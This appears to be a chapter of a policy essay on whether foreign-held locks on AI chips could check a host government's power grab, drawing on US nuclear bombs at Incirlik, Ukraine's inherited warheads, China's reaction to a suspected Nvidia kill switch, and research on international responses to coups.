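Unlike the internet's root key, the American nuclear bombs in Turkey have been through a coup attempt. In July 2016, rebel officers used Incirlik, the Turkish air base where the United States keeps the bombs. The base is in southern Turkey, about 70 miles from the Syrian border, and between two and three thousand Americans worked there at the time. The bombs carry PALs, the coded locks to which Sastry and colleagues compared multiparty control of chips, and Americans hold the codes. The host state was in turmoil for about a week, with bombs on its territory that only Americans could unlock.

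### The week of the coup

On the night of Friday, July 15, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) reports that a Turkish tanker aircraft took off from Incirlik to refuel the F-16s that would bomb parliament. Turkish officials also said tankers from the base had refuelled the plotters' jets, though WGBH (2016) noted that other evidence against personnel there was scarce.

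American jets were over Syria and Iraq that night when the base and its control tower lost power. Generators soon restored power to the tower. On Saturday, Turkey closed the airspace and sealed the base for several hours, which stopped American strikes on the Islamic State group. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* reported that the government had also cut the electricity because it believed some of the plotters had flown from Incirlik. But an American commander remembered the power failing on Friday night, while the coup was still under way, so it isn't certain who cut it first.

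Flights resumed on Sunday, July 17. By then Turkish police had arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and 11 other service members. Van had walked across the tarmac to beg the Americans for asylum. They refused, reportedly telling him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. Over the next few days the police sometimes drove onto the base to make arrests, but an American sergeant told reporters that they never searched American facilities. Mains power returned on Friday, July 22.

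In late July, crowds outside the base called for its closure, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a Congressional Research Service briefing. Erdogan accused the American general in charge of Middle East operations of "taking sides" with the plotters, which the general denied. At the start of August, the top US military officer, General Joseph Dunford, visited Turkey to ask for continued use of its bases and afterward said he had secured it. A foreign keyholder could expect similar treatment, since Erdogan accused the Americans of helping the plot even though they had turned away a suspected plotter.

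### What officials would confirm

The Pentagon's press secretary said on July 17 that the outage had not affected operations at the base, but an Air Force spokesman later admitted to water rationing and slightly fewer bombing missions. Defence officials had never acknowledged that there were nuclear weapons at Incirlik, and after the coup attempt they refused to answer questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up*.

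Almost everyone quoted an estimate of about 50 B61 bombs, made by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals. The FAS's *Urgent* explains his reasoning. Incirlik held 90 bombs in 2000, and around 2005 the United States took home the 40 it had set aside for Turkish aircraft. The estimate also fits the number of vaults, since a new security fence enclosed 21 of them and each normally held about two bombs. Woolf, writing for Congress, attributed the 50 to "unofficial reports". The closest thing to confirmation came in 2019, when an unnamed senior official discussed the weapons with the *New York Times*.

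The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much danger there was. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs that week, but if guards had turned someone away from a vault, the public would probably not have heard about it.

### Vaults, guards and codes

A B61 is a bomb dropped from aircraft and is nearly 12 feet long. The versions at Incirlik in 2016 could explode with the force of 300 to 170,000 tons of TNT. A thief would have had to get through several kinds of protection to use one.

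The bombs sit on racks in vaults under the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. The vaults hide the bombs and block access to them, and a thief who opened one would still need special equipment to move a bomb because it is so heavy. A double fence with lights, cameras and motion detectors surrounds the shelters, mainly to alert American guards with dogs, who then have to stop the intruder. Kristensen estimated that about 130 guards had no other duty, and other troops on the base could have helped them.

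If all of that fails, the PAL still blocks arming, and later types lock the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes. Separate sensors block arming unless the bomb has gone through the heights and speeds of a real drop, so a thief who got past the code would still have trouble detonating it on the ground.

A PAL can't stop anyone from loading a bomb onto a truck. Woolf explains that the protections are designed to cause delay "while security forces defeat the threat and restore control". The lock therefore relies on American or NATO troops to take the weapon back by force. Without those troops, a thief would have unlimited time to work on the bomb.

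Fear of unreliable hosts was one of the reasons for PALs. In 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited nuclear storage sites in Europe and returned worried. Their staff warned that the leaders of an army coup might seize "one or more of the inadequately protected weapons", and called this a real threat in Turkey, which had just had a coup. The staff claimed that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of Turkey. Norstad replied that officers had only checked that the standing evacuation plans were up to date. The National Security Archive (2019) released declassified records of both accounts. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe. This history makes PALs a closer precedent for a foreign veto than their usual association with terrorists and rogue generals suggests.

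### Were the bombs safe?

Wesley Clark, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in the 1990s, told the Los Angeles Times that the weapons were "very secure". He said that anyone who captured one would have something like "a block of concrete", and that the Americans could remove the bombs quickly if things got worse. Eric Edelman, a former US ambassador to Turkey, said he had no concern about their safety, although he worried that Erdogan's purge had left junior officers running the Turkish military. Many officials also dismissed the danger. Woolf reported that most experts thought the weapons weren't then vulnerable to theft and that a successful attempt was extremely unlikely.

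Robert Peurifoy, an engineer who had designed the first such controls for American weapons in Europe, disagreed. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he said, adding that it might not happen overnight but wouldn't take too long. Kristensen and Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, wanted the bombs out of Turkey because the country had become less stable and the war in Syria was close.

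Clark and Peurifoy mainly disagreed about what happens after a theft. Clark treated a locked bomb as worthless to whoever holds it, while Peurifoy thought someone competent could make it usable with enough time. Peurifoy's opinion deserves considerable weight because engineers don't often criticize their own locks. Woolf partly supports him, noting speculation that a determined group with inside help might eventually disable the PALs. But she adds that the group would have to do this while American and NATO forces used every means to recover the weapon.

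Clark's confidence about a quick removal looks less justified. Only one American squadron, based in Washington State, is qualified to airlift nuclear weapons, and its aircraft would have had to cross the Atlantic and land at an airfield that Turkey had closed the morning after the coup attempt. Removal was also politically risky. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned that if the United States declared Turkey too unstable for the bombs, people would ask whether Turkey was fit to be in NATO. In 2019, the senior official who spoke to the *New York Times* called the bombs "essentially Erdogan's hostages", because flying them out would effectively end the alliance with Turkey.

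Clark and Edelman were probably right about that week, and the critics were right that Incirlik had become a poor place to store nuclear weapons. Nobody is known to have touched a bomb, so the episode provides almost no evidence of how long a PAL would resist tampering.

### The Cyprus crisis of 1974

The United States had faced a similar problem in 1974, with two hosts at once. On July 15, Greece's military junta organised a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, and they seemed close to war.

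When Turkish troops landed in Cyprus in 1974, the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, sent American forces in Europe an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and anti-aircraft missiles in Greece. The Pentagon's official history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, describes the order, but censors have blacked out its instructions. It very likely concerned nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, assured Britain's foreign secretary by telephone during the crisis that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

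"Secured" may mean that American crews took the warheads off the aircraft and missiles and locked them away. They apparently didn't take them all home, since American bombs stayed in Greece until 2001. Schlesinger could give such an order because his own people were with the weapons. Even so, the official history mentions reports that the Turks weren't cooperating fully with American efforts, though the uncensored text doesn't identify those efforts.

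### Turkey takes over the bases in 1975

Turkey had invaded Cyprus with American equipment, which American law allowed it to use only for self-defence. Over President Ford's objections, Congress cut off military sales and aid to Turkey from February 5, 1975. The ban covered 24 fighter jets that Turkey had already bought on credit. Turkey was paying instalments, interest and storage fees on them while the United States refused to hand them over. American intelligence expected the Turkish air force to stop being an effective fighting force in about six months.

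The pressure won no concessions from Turkey over Cyprus, and on July 24 the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against easing the ban. The next day Turkey suspended American activities at the two countries' joint bases and announced that it was taking them over. In *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Operations in Turkey*, Ford (1975) acknowledged this with regret. The sites Turkey shut down included four important listening posts that gathered intelligence on the Soviet Union. Time's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara* described nationwide support for the move and quoted an Istanbul newspaper's headline, "Our flag is waving over the bases".

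Turkey let the Americans stay at Incirlik, but only for NATO work. On August 9, Ford discussed the weapons there with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the top US military officer. Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas" during the takeover, apparently meaning the bomb storage sites. The American officer in charge of a site could decide to start shooting if he lost contact with the outside, and Brown wanted to limit that authority to an obvious raid. To avoid a "nasty incident," Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and flying the weapons out. He didn't need to, because Turkey never moved against them, and Brown thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly.

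Congress relaxed the ban that October, but Turkey kept the listening posts closed. The Pentagon later calculated that the United States had lost more than 80 percent of the information it used to get from sites in Turkey. The United States regained access only in 1978, when the embargo ended. Schlesinger complained that the Turks had discovered their "blackmail power" over American facilities.

The embargo resembles an exporter's control more than an agreed veto, since Congress imposed it to punish Turkey's foreign policy. It is still a warning about what a host may do when a foreigner withholds something the host has paid for. Turkey couldn't reach the jets, which were in the United States, so it took the listening posts, which were within reach. It left the bombs alone, perhaps because the guards or the locks deterred it, or because it didn't want to leave NATO. The declassified documents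 don't settle which, so supporters of compute locks can't claim 1975 as a success.

### Where the bombs are now

As far as outsiders can tell, the United States kept its bombs in Turkey after the coup attempt. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (December 2025), who compile the FAS estimates, estimated that 20 to 30 were at Incirlik. They gave the same figure in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (March 2026), within a total of about 100 American bombs at six bases in five European countries. By January 2025, the B61-12, a newer guided version, had replaced all the older bombs in Europe. American personnel still guard the bombs, and using them in war would need the US president's authorisation.

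Kristensen still estimated about 50 weapons at Incirlik in 2019, so the later drop from that number doesn't show that Washington withdrew weapons out of fear in 2016. He and his colleagues attribute the decline across Europe partly to reduced storage capacity at Incirlik and at a base in Italy. Satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 show a transport plane parked outside the storage area, surrounded by armoured vehicles. The crews may have been moving weapons or practising an evacuation.

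In *Urgent*, Kristensen doubted that the Pentagon would agree to send nuclear weapons to Incirlik if none were already there, and warned that delivering the new model would amount to a fresh commitment. The United States delivered it anyway. An arrangement like this can evidently survive an attempted coup and years of bad relations, though partly because ending it would embarrass everyone.

### From bombs to chips

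Turkey and the United States each have, in effect, a veto over the use of the bombs at Incirlik. Turkey can't use them without American codes. The United States keeps no aircraft there to drop them, because Turkey doesn't allow it to base fighter-bombers at Incirlik permanently. It would have to fly some in or ship the bombs out, and either would require Turkish cooperation. A locked data centre would divide control between the host and the judge in much the same way.

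The judge is in a much weaker position than the Americans were. The United States owned the bombs, so a Turkish government that took them would have been stealing from a nuclear power, whereas the president in the opening scene would be seizing machines that his own country had probably bought. The Americans also had armed guards a few yards from the vaults and could, in principle, have flown the bombs home. The judge has no guards and can't remove a data centre. A treaty could station foreign soldiers there, but few governments would give foreign troops discretion to shoot at a data centre that processes their tax returns.

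PALs are meant to delay a thief until American troops arrive, but no troops are coming to help the judge. Any delay she causes is useful only if people inside the host country act during it. Three weeks without the machines might be long enough for some wavering soldiers and civil servants to refuse orders, or for a court to rule. If the president already controls the army and the courts, the delay mainly gives his engineers time to work on the chips.

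Host countries can also tolerate locked bombs much more easily than locked AI chips. A bomb can stay locked for its whole life without disrupting hospitals or other services, so an American president can withhold the code for 60 years without Turkish voters complaining. AI chips are useful only while they run, so every refusal to let them run harms the people who rely on them, and even a fairly honest government would have good reasons to want the lock off. A host country's president who breaks the lock gets a working data centre, which he can use for weather forecasts and medical research as well as for tracking the opposition. Ukraine, which inherited part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, had a stronger motive than Turkey to break foreign locks, but even its warheads had no everyday use.

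Chips are better suited to locking than bombs in a few ways. The locks at Incirlik must never fail, because even one unlocked bomb would be a catastrophe. The president needs thousands of chips, so a single unlocked one is nearly useless to him. And if the judge guesses wrong about how long the lock will last, it won't cause a nuclear explosion, though the result may be terrible for the president's opponents.

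Control of the electricity also works differently. At Incirlik, the outage inconvenienced the US forces, who had to run a war on generators. At a locked data centre, the president needs the power on, so he can't put pressure on the judge by cutting it. His opponents might cut it to stop him from using the machines. With Petrie's 2025 lock, an electrician who cut both the mains and the backup supply would also cancel the licences, so the machines would stay off until the judge signed again.

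## Would a host government seize the machines or build its own?

The president in the opening scene has three ways to get working AI chips without the judge's signature. He can send soldiers to take the data centre, or order the engineers who run it to remove the lock. He can also collect chips that never had a lock, long before anyone suspects him.

The host government's best option depends on where the restriction is. Petrie and the flexHEG designers want it inside the chip. It could also be in the software that manages the chips, or only in a contract under which a foreign cloud company promises to suspend service when a judge asks.

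| Where the restriction is | What he gains by taking the building | What he gains by ordering staff to remove it | What he gains by buying unlocked compute early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a contract | Working machines, once someone resets the passwords | Much the same, without the soldiers | Little that he couldn't take later |
| In the software | Machines that need new software before he can rely on them | Probably the quickest way out, if the staff have full access | Insurance in case the staff refuse |
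| In the chip | Whatever time is left on the licence, then a long job for specialist laboratories | Almost nothing, because the key is abroad | The most dependable way out |

A contract barely restrains a government that can change the law, although the company might cut off its access over the network before soldiers reach the machines. A software restriction works slightly better, because some of the engineers who could remove it may refuse, warn the newspapers or leave the country. This restores some of the check that was lost when AI replaced people who could refuse orders. But the government needs only a few willing engineers, and it can threaten the rest.

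If the chips contain a foreign-controlled lock, a leader planning a coup can't wait until the week of the coup to deal with it. He has to start years earlier, when buying chips looks like ordinary industrial policy and he may still be popular.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of the compute at the critical moment is worth 100 units to the president. He believes there is a probability p that the judge would use the veto and the lock would hold. If he replaced the locked compute in advance, he would lose 35 units, partly through the expense and partly through retaliation from the countries that supplied it.

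If he keeps the locked chips, he can expect 100 × (1 − p). If he replaces them, he gets the full 100 minus the 35 he spent, or 65. Replacing them is therefore better when p is above 0.35.

Making the veto more credible can make it less effective, because it gives him more reason to replace the locked chips early. At p = 0.34 he keeps them, and the veto stops about a third of power grabs. If the judge's public speeches raise p to 0.36, he replaces the chips and the veto stops none. In this version of the model, no keyholder, however determined, can stop more than 35 percent of attempts unless he underestimates her, which would be hard to arrange through a public treaty.

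The threat of prison deters him from attempting a power grab only when replacing the locked chips is very expensive. Suppose a failed attempt leaves him a further 100 worse off because he goes to prison. Keeping the locked chips is then worth 100 − 200p, and he replaces them once p passes 0.175, sooner than he would without the threat of prison. If replacement cost 120, more than the compute is worth to him, he would abandon the power grab once p passed 0.5.

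The cost of leaving therefore matters at least as much as the judge's courage. If replacement cost 80 instead of 35, the threshold would rise from 0.35 to 0.80. If replacement still cost 35 but leaving the scheme also meant losing cheap chips, software updates and a share in a joint AI project, together worth 25 to him, the threshold would rise to 0.60. Early detection would also raise it. If there were an even chance that suppliers would discover his purchases and block them after he had paid, his 35 would buy half as much protection, and the threshold would double from 0.35 to 0.70.

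A small reserve, like the 10 percent of AI systems that Davidson thought might be enough for a plotter, has the opposite effect. If a reserve that cost 10 gave the president half the value of the full compute, he would want it once p passed 0.20.

Most governments aren't planning a power grab. A government that sees only a one-in-five chance that it will do something the judge would block can save at most 20 by leaving, so it won't pay 35 to leave, even if it is certain she would act. This is a good reason to agree on a veto while the host's leaders are still decent. But decent leaders may also fear that foreigners will stop the chips over a trade dispute. If they see a 40 percent chance of that happening when the compute is worth 100 to them, they expect to lose 40 by staying and have as much reason to leave as a plotter has.

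No state has faced exactly this choice. Ukraine faced a similar one over nuclear warheads and China over AI chips, but neither had agreed to a foreign veto as a safeguard against its own leaders.

### Ukraine's locked warheads

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear force, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles, silos and bombers were on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow had the launch codes. Time put the total at 1,650 warheads. Of these, 1,240 were on missiles, with six on each of 130 SS-19s and ten on each of 46 SS-24s. Most of the rest were for aircraft.

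Ukraine first wanted its own veto. Under an agreement that the former Soviet republics signed at the end of December 1991, Russia's president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using nuclear weapons. But Moscow still had the technical means to launch without that consent, so Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, sought a technical way to block a launch from Ukrainian soil.

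In 1992 Ukraine's government took administrative command of the missile and bomber units, paying the troops and asking them to swear loyalty to Ukraine, though the codes stayed in Moscow. A Russian negotiator's memoir, published by the National Security Archive, lists General A. L. Kryzhko, who headed the defence ministry's office for this work, among Ukraine's delegates to later talks. Command of the troops probably already gave Kyiv a crude power to block a launch, since soldiers at a silo can disable a missile without knowing its code.

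Ukraine's position was like that of a state hosting compute, and Moscow's was like that of the keyholder. Ukraine asked for a second key before anyone accused it of trying to break Moscow's. A president who wanted to weaken the judge's position might begin with the same reasonable request.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted shipments of short-range nuclear weapons to Russia in March 1992, complaining that he had no assurance Russia was destroying them. He and Boris Yeltsin agreed on procedures in April, and the last of these weapons left Ukraine in May, ahead of a July deadline, according to Russia in Global Affairs.

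The long-range weapons took much longer. In 1993 Ukraine's parliament declared them Ukrainian property. Ukraine also stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles, Time reported. Senior Russian officers said Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes, especially on the bombs and air-launched cruise missiles, and would need six months to a year. Western analysts thought Ukraine could break the codes and take complete operational control in 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023).

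Nobody tested either estimate, and the Russian officers had an obvious interest in alarming Washington. Ukraine also faced problems besides the codes. Its factories had built some of the missiles, but it had no plant that could make replacement warheads, and neglected warheads become dangerous. Still, 25 months passed between the end of the Soviet Union and the deal in which Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons. If the estimates were roughly right, that was enough time to get past the locks, so the locks alone can't explain why Ukraine agreed.

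The deal came together slowly. In *Russian-Ukrainian Negotiations*, Dubinin (2005) describes a January 1993 meeting in Moscow that he attended for the Russian side. President Boris Yeltsin offered Ukraine security guarantees even before it ratified START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. The Ukrainian parliament ratified the treaty that November, but with conditions that would have let Ukraine keep much of the arsenal for the time being.

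In January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed in Moscow that all the warheads would go to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances. The three countries and Britain set out those assurances in the Budapest Memorandum that December. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

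One explanation for why Ukraine accepted is that it had little choice, because it couldn't afford to maintain the weapons, many of the missiles were near the end of their service lives, and Moscow still controlled the codes. George Bogden, a fellow at Columbia Law School, disputes this. According to Euromaidan Press, he uses newly released files to argue that Ukraine could have taken control and that Washington made a mistake in pressing it to disarm. Ukraine may also have accepted because most of its leaders didn't much want the weapons, since they didn't yet think of Russia as an enemy.

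Budjeryn (2022), drawing on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States, gives weight to several causes, including the ideas about security that were forming in each new state and an international climate in which the Cold War had ended and arms control was succeeding. This kind of explanation fits the dates best. The locks only had to delay Ukraine until the three governments had agreed on what it would get in return. Bogden's complaint is partly that Ukraine got too little, which is easy to understand after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

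The case is moderately encouraging for supporters of a compute veto. Ukraine would have lost a great deal of money, recognition and Western help by leaving Moscow's control, and both Washington and Moscow were watching for signs that it was trying to. The model predicts that a host will stay under these conditions. But a host with locked data centres would want a much better offer than Ukraine got, because it uses those machines every day.

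### China and the suspected kill switch

China has responded to a suspected remote lock on foreign chips, though no one has shown that the lock existed. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted an effective ban on selling China the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

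China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the H20 chip's security risks and hand over supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. That evening Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control.

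Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip in the longer denial that compared a kill switch to a car dealer's remote brake. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip in 1993, with a system that kept spare keys for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence.

The Clipper chip is fair evidence that buyers avoid hardware when a government holds a key to it. It is weaker evidence about an agreed veto, because the host would have negotiated the lock and its engineers could inspect the design. For China, though, Nvidia's denial that its chips had a hidden switch was of limited value, because it is very hard to prove that a complicated chip has none, and a company that had secretly built one would be unlikely to admit it.

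On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the chip. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state or private companies. That emphasis suggests a real security worry, because a government that only wanted to help Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would have had just as much reason to discourage the use of H20s for shopping apps.

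But China had started its turn to domestic chips years earlier. The United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019 and later extended the restrictions to China as a whole. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) puts China's investment in making its own AI chips at close to $100 billion through one state fund alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before export controls (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). When President Trump later agreed to sales of the stronger H200, Beijing was already steering buyers towards local chips.

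Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips there in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. The brokerage Bernstein had expected Nvidia's share to shrink to about 8 percent for the whole of 2026, so the decline through June was slower than forecast. Chinese chips had passed half the market by July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

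Fear of a kill switch was probably a secondary cause of China's shift toward local chips, and perhaps partly a pretext. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips, and a rule that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. American limits on supply would have pushed China in the same direction even if nobody had suggested a remote switch.

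Some Chinese buyers evidently still prefer Nvidia. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also spoke of intermediaries in third countries, and of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

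A president who wanted a secret reserve could use the same routes. Renting would help him least, because a data centre in Malaysia is subject to control by Malaysia's police and its own suppliers, so he would only exchange one foreign veto for another. He would control smuggled chips, provided they had no lock of their own.

### The Chip Security Act

The best-known proposal in Congress for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton's version would give exporters 180 days to add location checks to advanced chips, and would require them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or was tampered with. It also provides for stronger protections in a later phase, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. An August 2025 House text, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year and required only technology that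 was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect.

The bill moved slowly. It cleared committee in March 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* presented it as a way to make American chips harder to steal. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include this bill and two other chip bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In mid-November, the three chip bills were still only under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach a tracking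 requirement to the final package, which was not yet law in early December.

Nvidia has moved ahead of Congress. It now requires foreign neoclouds to use software that will verify the identity and location of its products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

A location check can't stop a chip from running, but a suspicious buyer would notice the plan to add stronger protections later. China's regulator therefore summoned Nvidia over a danger that the company denied. At the time, a tracking rule was only under discussion, and Congress still hadn't passed it 16 months later. In the model, p is the host's own estimate, so a debate in Washington can raise it, just as a working lock can.

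This is a problem for anyone who hopes to introduce foreign vetoes gradually, beginning with harmless measures. Even if engineers began work today, chips with strong locks probably wouldn't be widespread before 2032. A host that expected them would have more than five years to stockpile unlocked ones.

### Does a rival's behaviour predict an ally's?

China has close to the strongest possible case for replacing American chips with its own. It regards the United States as a rival, so it has good reason to expect that an American off switch would be used in a crisis. It can also bear the cost of replacement, because it has a vast home market, experienced chip designers and the money to subsidise them for a decade. It would probably have wanted its own chips regardless of what Nvidia said.

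Canada or the Netherlands would start from a much lower p, since neither seriously expects its allies to shut down its data centres. Each would also lose more by leaving, because it depends on the same allies for trade and defence. Yet close allies have a milder form of the same suspicion. Egan reports that even they have been calling for compute that the United States doesn't control, and warns that relying heavily on restrictions may encourage rival supply chains. Calling for such compute is much easier than building it, so these statements are better evidence of what those governments fear than of what they will do.

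A small, poor host such as Kenya couldn't afford to copy China's response, and might see little reason to if it had few machines subject to the lock. It could change suppliers instead, as the African officials who talked to Huawei about Chinese-made chips were considering. Its decision would then depend on whether China had chips to spare. In June 2026, Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to an analyst quoted by ABC News, so Huawei had plenty of customers at home.

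A suspicious host will therefore probably move in the same direction as China, though China's progress is a poor guide to how far that host will get. A Chinese industry built to escape American control could also eventually sell unlocked chips to other governments, giving them an alternative to seizing machines or building their own.

### What stops most states from building their own

A determined government can build a data centre in a few years, but advanced chips are much harder to replace. No country can make one alone, as ABC News points out. Production depends on American designers, Taiwanese factories, South Korean firms for much of the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. A host that quarrelled with a keyholder in one of these countries might also lose access to suppliers in the others.

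Wealth doesn't remove the need to import chips. The United Arab Emirates is rich and has abundant energy, but Egan describes an agreement announced in May 2025 under which it planned to import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with American security measures still to be settled. If a state with those advantages prefers to import, most others will have no alternative. For them, building their own machines means, in practice, stockpiling unlocked chips made elsewhere.

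Hoarding chips gets easier with time, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. Egan estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years and to about a twentieth in three. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, partly because chips also improve. Egan's rate applies to training, and the compute needed to run a model may fall at a different rate. But a president who wants to replace clerks and censors doesn't need the best model, so a store of chips too small for his purposes in 2026 might be large enough in 2029.

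Suppliers could make hoarding harder by selling only locked chips. Because so few companies and countries control the essential steps, an agreement among them would cover most new production, and customs officers or auditors could look for large stocks of older chips. Such an agreement would also raise the cost of leaving, which in the model keeps a host using locked chips even when it expects the keyholder to act. The agreement would work much less well without China, because if Chinese factories exported unlocked AI chips in quantity, the cost of leaving would fall for every host.

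## Would foreign keyholders act against a friendly government?

A host country would give keys to its AI compute mainly to allies, because few governments would let an enemy switch off their machines. But allies have the most to lose by using a key. Suppose the judge in the opening scene comes from a country whose navy uses the president's ports and whose factories build his fighter jets. If she uses her key to stop his chips, her country could lose the ports and the contracts within a week, and most of the people she helps can't vote in her country.

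No foreign keyholder has had to decide whether to act against a friendly government. The closest evidence comes from governments that could have withheld aid, weapons or recognition from a friendly country after a coup. This evidence may overstate keyholders' willingness to act, because cutting aid does much less damage than shutting down a state's computers. It may also understate their willingness, because aid cuts seldom reverse a coup, and a government might accept a quarrel with an ally if its action could stop the coup.

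### How governments have reacted to coups

Coups against democracies get more foreign attention than other coups. Shannon, Thyne and colleagues found this in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (2015) by counting the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries that had coups between 1950 and 2011. Wealthy countries also drew more signals, but heavy traders and oil producers didn't necessarily. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that principles seemed to matter more than material interests.

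That sounds encouraging, but the sender of a signal may give up very little. A count of signals doesn't show whether anyone gave up a military base or an arms contract, as a keyholder might have to.

Marinov and Goemans (2013), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 put a lasting ruler in power, while most since then have led to competitive elections. *Electoral Reversals*, a draft of the same research, used data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 and found that countries dependent on Western aid were more likely to hold elections after a coup, but only after the Cold War ended. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, explains that coup leaders could no longer turn to the Soviet Union for aid, and couldn't pay their troops without Western money.

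*Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008), an earlier draft, includes a simple model of the plotter's choice after he seizes power. He can try to keep power, which is worth 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails, or he can call an election, which is worth however much he likes the policies a typical voter would choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has an 80 percent chance of keeping power and values an election at 0.5. He tries to keep power, because the expected value of trying is 0.8. If losing aid cuts his chance to 40 percent, he calls an election.

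The prospect of an aid cut may deter a plotter from attempting a coup. If his coup has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, that prospect lowers its expected value from 0.48 to 0.30. If he values life under the current government at 0.4, he would attempt the coup only if he did not expect the cut.

A president who has just lost an election is harder to sway with foreign pressure, because he already knows what the voters want. If he values another election one-tenth as much as keeping power, the pressure has to push his chance of keeping power below 10 percent before he gives in. The results on aid and elections are therefore a poor guide to how much pressure would work on him.

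Western donors have also lost the monopoly that Goemans described. Lendzoumbou (2025), in *Aid sanctions and constitutional order*, studied 35 coups in 19 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2023 and found that sanctions fail when a junta can turn to Russia for military support and China for economic partnerships. The United States enforced aid sanctions in 83 percent of cases and France in only 40 percent, which Lendzoumbou attributes to French strategic interests.

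The American figure is higher than a cynic would expect, but France, which had closer ties to many of these governments, acted less than half as often. This suggests that close allies may be reluctant to use a veto. In April 2021, for example, a military council in Chad installed the dead president's son, bypassing the head of parliament, who was next in line. President Emmanuel Macron flew in for the funeral and promised to defend Chad's stability.

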